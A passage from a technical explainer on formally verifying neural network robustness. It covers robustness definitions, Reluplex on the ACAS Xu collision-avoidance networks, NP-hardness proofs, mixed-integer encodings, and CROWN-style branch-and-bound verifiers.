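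The two-input network from the first section shows the same thing. Around (0.6, 0.2), with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, its output never moves by more than twice the change in the input, so it is Lipschitz robust with L = 2, yet its prediction changes at (0.4, 0.4). The margin connects the two kinds of definition. If each score can move by at most δ, the predicted class cannot change when the margin exceeds 2δ. At (0.6, 0.2), the margin is only 0.3, while the score of class A can fall by 0.4.

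Casadio and colleagues then measured how often real networks satisfy each property. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, and a reduced version of GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with ten classes each. The networks had only 30 hidden neurons, to suit the verifier, Marabou. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and three others each with an extra penalty for violating one of the properties. They limited perturbations to ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, set δ and L to 10, and tested 200 images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

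| Training | Classification robustness, clothing | Classification robustness, signs | Standard robustness, clothing | Standard robustness, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 3.0 | 65.8 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 97.0 |

Of 200 images, 1.5 per cent is three and 0.5 per cent is one. Lipschitz training raised these counts to 68 and nine. Training for strong classification robustness raised the count by one image per dataset, too few to show an effect. The theory may not apply to these networks, because they end in a clamp that limits scores to between −100 and 100, and such scores are not probabilities.

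No network was proved to satisfy Lipschitz robustness on any image, even when trained for it. Casadio and colleagues call the property not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so in some cases the property may hold but the solver failed to prove it. They conclude that training for a stronger property helps in verifying a weaker one. The results support this for standard robustness, but the test for it was lenient. It allowed the output to change by 10, whereas Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 would limit the change to 1. This also helps explain how a network could pass the standard robustness test on every clothing image but keep its class on only a third of them.

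Casadio and colleagues also checked by random sampling and got very different results. The points they sampled from the ball satisfied standard robustness 100 per cent of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98 per cent of the time. They set these results aside as deceptively high. The limit of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) is harsh, but random changes rarely do much damage, as the 2013 experiment had shown.

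### Choices inside the formula

Classification robustness compares the network's output with the true label y, while the formula of Katz and colleagues compares it with the network's prediction at x₀. If the network misclassifies the original image, classification robustness is false, but the formula may still be true. Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own prediction, because a penalty based on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness.

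Classification robustness can also be impossible to satisfy at two images at once. If the images have different labels and are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and a point in the overlap would need both labels. Standard robustness avoids this problem because it lets the class change gradually near a boundary. Katz and colleagues had recommended a nearly identical definition in 2017 for this reason.

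The norm affects which tools can check the property. Katz and colleagues could encode ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits because both reduce to linear constraints and ReLUs. An ℓ2 limit contains squares, which their solver couldn't handle. Choosing ε is harder because a sensible limit differs from image to image. A clear 7 should withstand a larger change than one that already looks like a 1. Most benchmarks still use a single ε for a whole dataset.

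Another choice is whether to clip the perturbation set to valid pixel values. The 2013 search kept every pixel between 0 and 1, but none of the four formulas above includes that condition. An unclipped ball around an image with a black background contains points with negative brightness, and a verifier may return one of them as a counterexample even though it isn't a valid image. A proof over the unclipped ball still holds for real images, but it is harder to obtain than a proof over the clipped set.

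All of these definitions apply to one image at a time. The obvious global version requires every pair of inputs within δ of each other to have the same label. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this too strong to be of practical use. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. If a classifier tells cats from dogs, any path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog crosses a boundary, and points just before and just after it are within δ of each other but have different labels.

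Katz and colleagues proposed a global property that limits how much each class's confidence can differ between two nearby inputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network, one for each input, and a large input region leaves many more ReLUs undecided. Their solver could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

Mangal and colleagues suggested a compromise that requires pairs of nearby inputs, drawn at random from the distribution the network will receive in use, to satisfy the Lipschitz condition with probability at least 1 − ε (here ε is a failure rate, not a distance). This may suit a network that faces only ordinary noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for the rare pairs that violate the condition.

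### Handing the property to a tool

Most verifiers take two files. One contains the network in a format called ONNX, and the other contains the property in a language called VNN-LIB, which describes a *counterexample*. For the two-input network at (0.6, 0.2) with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the property takes three lines:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.5) (<= X[0] 0.7)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.1) (<= X[1] 0.3)))
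(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

X holds the inputs and Y the scores, with class A at position 0. The operator comes before the numbers it compares, so the last line means that class B scores at least as much as class A. The query is satisfiable if some input in the box makes B win or tie. Here it is unsatisfiable, which proves local robustness, because A never scores below 0.2 in this box and B always scores 0.1. Widening the box to a limit of 0.2 makes the query satisfiable, and a solver could return (0.4, 0.4).

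With ten classes, the last line becomes an "or" over the nine wrong ones, since it is an error if any of them wins. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that whoever writes the query has to do this negation by hand. A mistake can produce a result that looks like a proof of robustness. Writing "and" instead of "or" asks for an input at which all nine wrong classes match or beat the right one, so "unsatisfiable" proves only that the right class never comes last. Contradictory bounds on a pixel are worse, because they make any query unsatisfiable.

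Such slips are hard to spot in a long file. In the same paper, a robustness property for small digit images takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Higher-level languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let users write "for every perturbation" directly, state the valid-pixel condition once and reuse it for a whole dataset. A compiler then produces the queries.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a precise syntax and meaning for the new version and formalises both in the proof assistant Agda. A query now begins by declaring each network with its inputs, outputs and number types. It can declare two copies of the same network, as global robustness requires. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on exact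 real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounding. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

Local robustness is desirable only if the right answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images where it doesn't. They use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for images in which a small change alters what a person sees but the network keeps its old answer.

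For each MNIST digit, the researchers' program found the training image of another class that, after a slight rotation or shift, was closest to it. The program then used that image to alter the digit within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

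At a limit of 0.3, this happened for 21 per cent of the automatic examples and 26 per cent of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 per cent. All the labellers gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness alone does not explain these results.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label for 96 per cent but matched the people's labels for only 63 per cent. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched them for 12 per cent. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed these errors because the network must keep the original label on every image a certificate covers, including those that people now read as a different digit.

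An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 is very large for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0.5, every digit could be changed into the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier could be certified correct on digits from two different classes. A perfect classifier would change its answer exactly where the true class changes, so its d(x) would equal the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. A larger certified radius is an improvement only up to that distance, because beyond it the classifier would misclassify that image.

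Choosing ε more carefully helps, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that it can't fully solve the problem. Under a simple norm, some changes that alter an image's class are smaller than others that don't. In one of their ImageNet examples, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird plainly visible. They also prove that a distance which always ranked images of the same class as closer would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

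It is less clear how much this matters at the usual benchmark limits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which networks were robust to large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, about a third of the smaller figure, which leaves some margin but doesn't guarantee that every picture keeps its class.

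Even MNIST networks trained against small changes, below 0.1, agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary network did. This result is about what networks learn and doesn't make a certificate at 0.1 wrong.

### Changes that the ball leaves out

The ball also excludes many changes that people barely notice. Brightening a picture by 20 grey levels leaves its content untouched, but 20/255 is well outside a limit of 8/255. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the ℓ∞ distance is close to 1. A small sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels almost completely. A certificate at 8/255 covers none of these cases, which are more likely on a road than carefully calculated faint noise.

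The definition of local robustness does not require a ball. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: the input must be admissible, it must be close enough to the original, and it must cause the unwanted behaviour. In the 2013 problem, admissible inputs are those with valid pixels, and closeness is measured by ℓ2 distance. The admissible inputs could instead be all brightened or rotated versions of a picture. They could also be all the images a renderer can produce from scene descriptions, with distance measured between the descriptions. Camera motion can then be expressed as a small range of camera positions and angles.

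Brightness is easy to specify in this way. A new first layer adds a single number b to every pixel of a fixed image, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The query bounds only b, for example between −0.08 and 0.08. This perturbation set has one dimension instead of thousands, and it contains images that lie outside a ball of radius 8/255. Rotation is harder because pixel values depend nonlinearly on the angle, so the verifier has to bound the rotation step too.

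For changes without a simple formula, such as a different style of handwriting, a generative network can replace the added layer. It turns a few numbers into an altered image, and the verifier proves that the classifier's answer stays the same over a range of those numbers. Ladner and colleagues list a distribution-shift benchmark of this kind among the competition tasks. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may cover unrealistic changes or miss common ones.

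In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead take the shape of the set from the data. For each image, they find its 500 nearest neighbours and measure the directions in which these differ most. They then classify many copies of the image with random noise added along those directions, which gives a statistical certificate for an ellipsoid that is longest in those directions.

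On a task of detecting smiles in face photographs, they report a certified accuracy of 92 per cent at a noise setting of 0.5, against 45 per cent for the usual round noise. This comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same setting produces different amounts of noise for each method and the certified regions are different sets. A network that always gave the same answer would also score about 45 per cent on this yes-or-no task. The ellipsoid is completely flat in every direction outside those the neighbours span, so the certificate does not cover even a tiny change in such a direction, and an attacker would be free to make one.

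## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the first solvers

Local robustness requires only that a network's answer stay the same, but for some networks engineers can also state what the answer should be. The best-known examples are the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks became a standard test for verifiers.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to stay on course or turn when another aircraft is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex*, the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which caused concern because certified flight computers have little memory. The developers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

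Each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score, unlike the image classifiers described earlier, which choose the class with the highest. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total.

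### Properties that name the right answer

The Reluplex team wrote down ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying fast towards the aircraft. Another requires the output "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Albarghouthi classes such requirements as safety properties, which forbid a system from reaching a bad state.

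A safety property can catch errors that local robustness allows. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be locally robust at every input, but it would violate both of these properties. Writing a safety property requires knowing the right answer for a whole region of inputs. That is feasible when the inputs are five physical quantities, but nobody can write down bounds on pixel values that describe all pictures of a stop sign.

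Even experts can get such a property wrong. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks the team checked. The team later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because they strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

The guarantees are also narrow. In the head-on property, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second. Ruling out "clear of conflict" at that point is a sanity check and doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. Showing that would require combining the proof with a model of how the aircraft move when they follow the advice, as *Reluplex* acknowledges.

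### Simplex with broken ReLUs

As with local robustness, a verifier proves the head-on property by showing that no counterexample exists. Here, a counterexample is an input in the stated region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The network's layers contribute linear equations, and the region and the scores contribute linear inequalities. Without ReLUs, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, would quickly find a counterexample or show that there is none.

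Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may violate some bounds. It treats some variables as free and computes the others from them. If a free variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back. If a computed variable is out of bounds, simplex rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with a free one that can still move within its bounds, a step called a pivot. The correction may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex then corrects. It stops when all variables are within their bounds, which gives a solution, or when a computed variable is out of bounds and no free variable can move within its own bounds to bring it closer, which proves that no solution exists.

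Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the output variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input variable. A small example from the paper has an input x and two ReLUs. The first has input p = x and output P, the second has input q = −x and output Q, and the network returns y = P + Q. The problem is to determine whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1.

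1. All variables start at 0. The equations hold, but y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Because y = P + Q, it also raises P to 0.5. All bounds now hold, but the first ReLU has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible.
3. Reluplex repairs this ReLU by raising its input p to 0.5.
4. The equations then require x = 0.5 and q = −0.5. The second ReLU has a negative input and an output of 0, as it should, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

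Reluplex does not have to decide in advance which ReLUs are on or off. But repairing one ReLU can break another, so repairs alone might go on forever. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it *splits* on that ReLU, examining one case in which it is on (its output equals its input) and another in which it is off (its output is zero). The ReLU is linear in each case.

Reluplex limits the number of splits in two further ways. First, it uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative, that ReLU is permanently on, so it needs no split. The team often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs determined whether all the others were on or off. Second, when Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can abandon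 the three later ones at once.

The simplest alternative is to solve a separate linear problem for every combination of on and off ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For the property that took longest, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or roughly 37,000 per network.

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines a search through yes-or-no choices with a specialised method, here one for arithmetic. Earlier SMT-based tools for neural networks had handled at most about 20 hidden units. Reluplex's developers gave eight simple queries on ACAS Xu networks to general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours per query. Two SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Reluplex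 solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. But all eight queries had solutions, so the comparison didn't test how well the solvers prove that a query has no solution.

### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

The ten properties do require such proofs. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and required answer | Networks | Result | Time |
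|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never scored worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
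| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
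| Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The violation after "weak left" was a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those simulations could not rule out further errors of this kind.

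The size of the input region strongly affects solving time. The head-on property covers a narrow range of distances and angles, and took about 11 minutes per network to check. The property that timed out covers every direction, every heading and nearly the full range of speeds.

The team also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network, allowing each of the five inputs to change by at most δ (an ℓ∞ bound). Since the same δ applies to distances, angles and speeds, it is presumably measured on inputs rescaled to similar ranges.

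| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not robust, 135 s | not robust, 239 s | not robust, 24 s | robust, 609 s | robust, 57 s |
| 2 | robust, 5,880 s | robust, 1,167 s | robust, 285 s | robust, 57 s | robust, 5 s |
| 3 | robust, 863 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 1 s |
| 4 | not robust, 2 s | not robust, 977 s | not robust, 1,168 s | robust, 656 s | robust, 7 s |
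| 5 | robust, 14,560 s | robust, 4,344 s | robust, 1,331 s | robust, 221 s | robust, 6 s |

Proofs took longer at larger radii for every point. At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold raised the time from 6 seconds to four hours. The time needed to find a counterexample did not consistently rise or fall with the radius. At point 4, Reluplex found one in 2 seconds at the largest radius but needed almost 20 minutes at 0.05. At point 1, the search at 0.05 was the fastest of the three that found a counterexample.

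Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The program that produced these results used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so there is a small risk that rounding errors made its proofs wrong.

### Why exact verification is hard

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. *Reluplex* included a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. When the constraints describe a violation of the property being verified, such an input is a counterexample. A counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to give every true robustness claim a short proof.

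The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

With thousands of variables, such formulas can be extremely hard to solve. To turn the formula into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false and use three small building blocks, or "gadgets":

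- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)
- and = the sum of the results for all the brackets

The "or" gadget returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0, and it returns 0 if all three inputs are 0. For the formula above, the network's output is 3 exactly when all three brackets are true, so a verifier that determines whether the output can reach 3 also solves the puzzle.

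This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts any number in between. *Reluplex* added a gadget that was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the gadget fails, because every input from 0 to 1 passes its test. If all inputs are 0.5, the three inputs of each "or" gadget add up to 1.5, so every bracket counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution.

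Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty gadget with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof. *Reluplex* had offered the violating input itself as the evidence for a "yes", without showing that one can always write such an input down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, everything left is linear, and a computer can solve it quickly. They never doubted that the theorem was true, and a later version of the Reluplex paper had already repaired the faulty gadget in another way.

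Restricting the network's design doesn't remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − the sum of one bracket's three terms)

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. With all inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every bracket is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

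The same construction shows that local robustness is hard to verify. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Let class A have a constant score of n/2 and class B the score above. At the centre, B scores 0, so A wins. A tie counts as an error, and whether B can tie with A anywhere in the ball depends on whether the formula has a solution. The sat_relu benchmark in the 2026 verification competition tests verifiers on networks that encode formulas. Ladner and colleagues list 100 such networks, with 2 to 100 inputs.

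The theorem implies that no algorithm can answer every such question in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is still open.

Verifying a typical trained network may still be feasible, because the theorem concerns the worst cases and its proof uses networks built to be difficult. Sälzer and Lange's argument also implies that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. By the same reasoning, a ReLU that is on (or off) throughout the perturbation set adds no cases to check. A large network can therefore be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs can switch within the set.

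### One switch per ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made good use of this. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU has input x and output y, and that x stays between l and u over the perturbation set. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and y = x. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the ReLU is *unstable*, and it needs a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

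- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires the input to be at most 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first then requires the input to be at least 0. Together, the two cases describe the ReLU exactly.

The two-input network from the first section shows when switches are needed. Its first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, which is 0.4 at the point (0.6, 0.2). With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the difference stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so this ReLU is always on and the other is always off. The network is therefore linear throughout the set and needs no switches. With a limit of 0.3, the difference ranges from −0.2 to 1, and both ReLUs need switches.

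A solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem. It tries 0 and 1 separately only if the linear problem doesn't settle the question. Tight bounds l and u matter because they limit how much the linear problem can differ from the real ReLU. With l = −0.2 and u = 1, a ReLU whose input is 0 can have an output of up to 0.17 in the linear problem, when the true output is 0. If the bounds are set to −1,000 and 1,000 to be safe, the output can be as high as 500. The Reluplex team used a very large constant of this kind when they tested Gurobi, which may partly explain why Gurobi did so badly.

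Tjeng and colleagues found good bounds by using a fast, rough method first, then a slower one only for ReLUs that still looked unstable. To test how much the bounds mattered, they replaced each pair of lower and upper bounds, l and u, with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

They reported solving times two to three orders of magnitude shorter than Reluplex's on small MNIST networks, although they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper. They were also the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The network had 4,804 ReLUs and had been trained to make proofs easier. In about ten hours on eight processor cores, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the 10,000 test images (including those the network already got wrong) and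 certified the rest, so certified accuracy and true robust accuracy were both 95.62 per cent. A strong gradient attack had found adversarial examples for only 4.11 per cent, missing 27 images.

The time depended much more on the unstable ReLUs than on the total number. These are averages per image for five MNIST networks at the same limit:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
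|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

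The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. Although the slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, many of them were unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any wrong classes in advance. For the two networks at the top of the table, it ruled out an average of between six and seven of the nine wrong classes.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31 per cent of the test images. Exact methods could handle a network of that size because its training had made it easy to verify. However, the network misclassified 73 per cent of the unaltered images, and its certified accuracy was about 22 per cent.

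### From days to minutes

In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing time on the ten ACAS Xu properties, including 50 hours for one proof but not counting the runs that timed out. In the 2026 competition, the ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 tasks, each pairing a network with a property, and a total time limit of six hours, or an average of 116 seconds per task.

Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since most current tools run branch and bound on graphics processors. The early methods are still in use, though. Ladner and colleagues describe one entrant, NeuralSAT, that learns from contradictions as SMT solvers do, and another, α,β-CROWN, that still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

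## How current verifiers work, and the 2026 competition

Exact methods become slow because they may have to try both states of every unstable ReLU. Most current verifiers delay this search as long as possible. They first compute a quick lower bound on the margin and stop if it is positive. If it isn't, they split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a strategy known as *branch and bound*. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show every step.

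### Intervals and lines on a small network

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The smallest possible margin is 0.5. If both ReLUs are on, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, its output is also at most 2. A verifier has to show that m is positive without reasoning specific to this network, using rules that work just as well on a network with a million ReLUs.

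The simplest rule is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each number:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂.
- Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 2.
- So m ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

The bound is negative, so it proves nothing. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two ReLUs sharing their inputs. One reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the other only at (1, −1), so they can't both be 2 at once.

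A better rule replaces each ReLU with a straight line. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound improves by 1 but is still negative. At the input (1, 0), for example, the lines give 1.5 for each ReLU, whose true value is 1.

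### Splitting into cases

The line is loose only because the ReLU could be on or off. The verifier can remove that uncertainty by considering the two cases separately, starting with the sign of x₁ + x₂.

**Case 1: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.** The first ReLU is off and contributes nothing. The second keeps its line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≥ 0.5

The last step holds because x₁ − x₂ is at most 2. This case is proved.

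**Case 2: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.** The first ReLU now equals x₁ + x₂ exactly:

m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5

The bound is lowest at (1, 1), where the line gives 1 for the second ReLU, whose true value is 0. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- **Case 2a: x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.** The second ReLU is off, so m = 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.5.
- **Case 2b: x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.** Both ReLUs are on, so m = 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

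Cases 1, 2a and 2b cover the whole square, and m is at least 0.5 in each, which proves the property. Two ReLUs have four on-off combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because the line gave a good enough bound to prove Case 1 without splitting it further. On a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, a proof is feasible only if most branches end early in this way.

A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance by halving the range of x₁. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five, but badly for images with thousands of pixels. PyRAT, an entrant from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

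### Linear bounds in deep networks

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published the closely related DeepPoly in 2019. Both extend the line argument to networks with many layers by working backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace every unstable ReLU with a line. If its weight in the sum is negative, use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the lowest and highest values its input z can take. If the weight is positive, use a lower line αz, with α between 0 and 1. Stable ReLUs need no approximation.
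3. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute those sums and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, which gives m ≥ a·x + c.

The minimum of a·x + c over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

because the worst perturbation moves each input by ε against the sign of its weight. For an ℓ2 ball, the length of a replaces the sum of absolute values. In the small network, x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1, a = (−1, 0) and c = 0.5, which gives −0.5 again.

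Step 2 needs l and u for every ReLU. The verifier finds them by running the same procedure from each hidden layer in turn, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Loose bounds in an early layer also loosen the lines in every later layer.

The whole computation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, so a verifier can bound thousands of branches in a single batch. This is probably the main reason the approach overtook solvers that treat each case as a separate linear program.

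### Adjusting the slopes and using the splits

CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope α of the lower line by a simple rule, setting it to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. This rule can give loose bounds. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its true minimum for z between −2 and 2 is 0.

- With α = 0, the lower bound is −z/2, which falls to −1.
- With α = 1, it is z/2, which also falls to −1.
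- With α = ½, it is exactly 0.

α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment without making the verifier unsound. In the small network it would gain nothing, because both ReLUs have negative weights there and use only the upper line.

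β-CROWN (Shiqi Wang and colleagues, 2021) deals with a weakness of splitting. In a case such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the verifier knows that the ReLU is off, but it still minimises the final linear bound over the whole box, including points that don't belong to the case. Suppose that bound is 1 − x₁ − x₂. Over the whole square it falls to −1 at (1, 1), but (1, 1) violates x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

β-CROWN adds the term β(x₁ + x₂), with β at least 0. Inside the case this term is never positive, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 the sum is simply 1, which is the true minimum for the case. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price for violating the constraint. Each split has its own, and gradient ascent adjusts them together with the slopes.

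### The convex relaxation barrier

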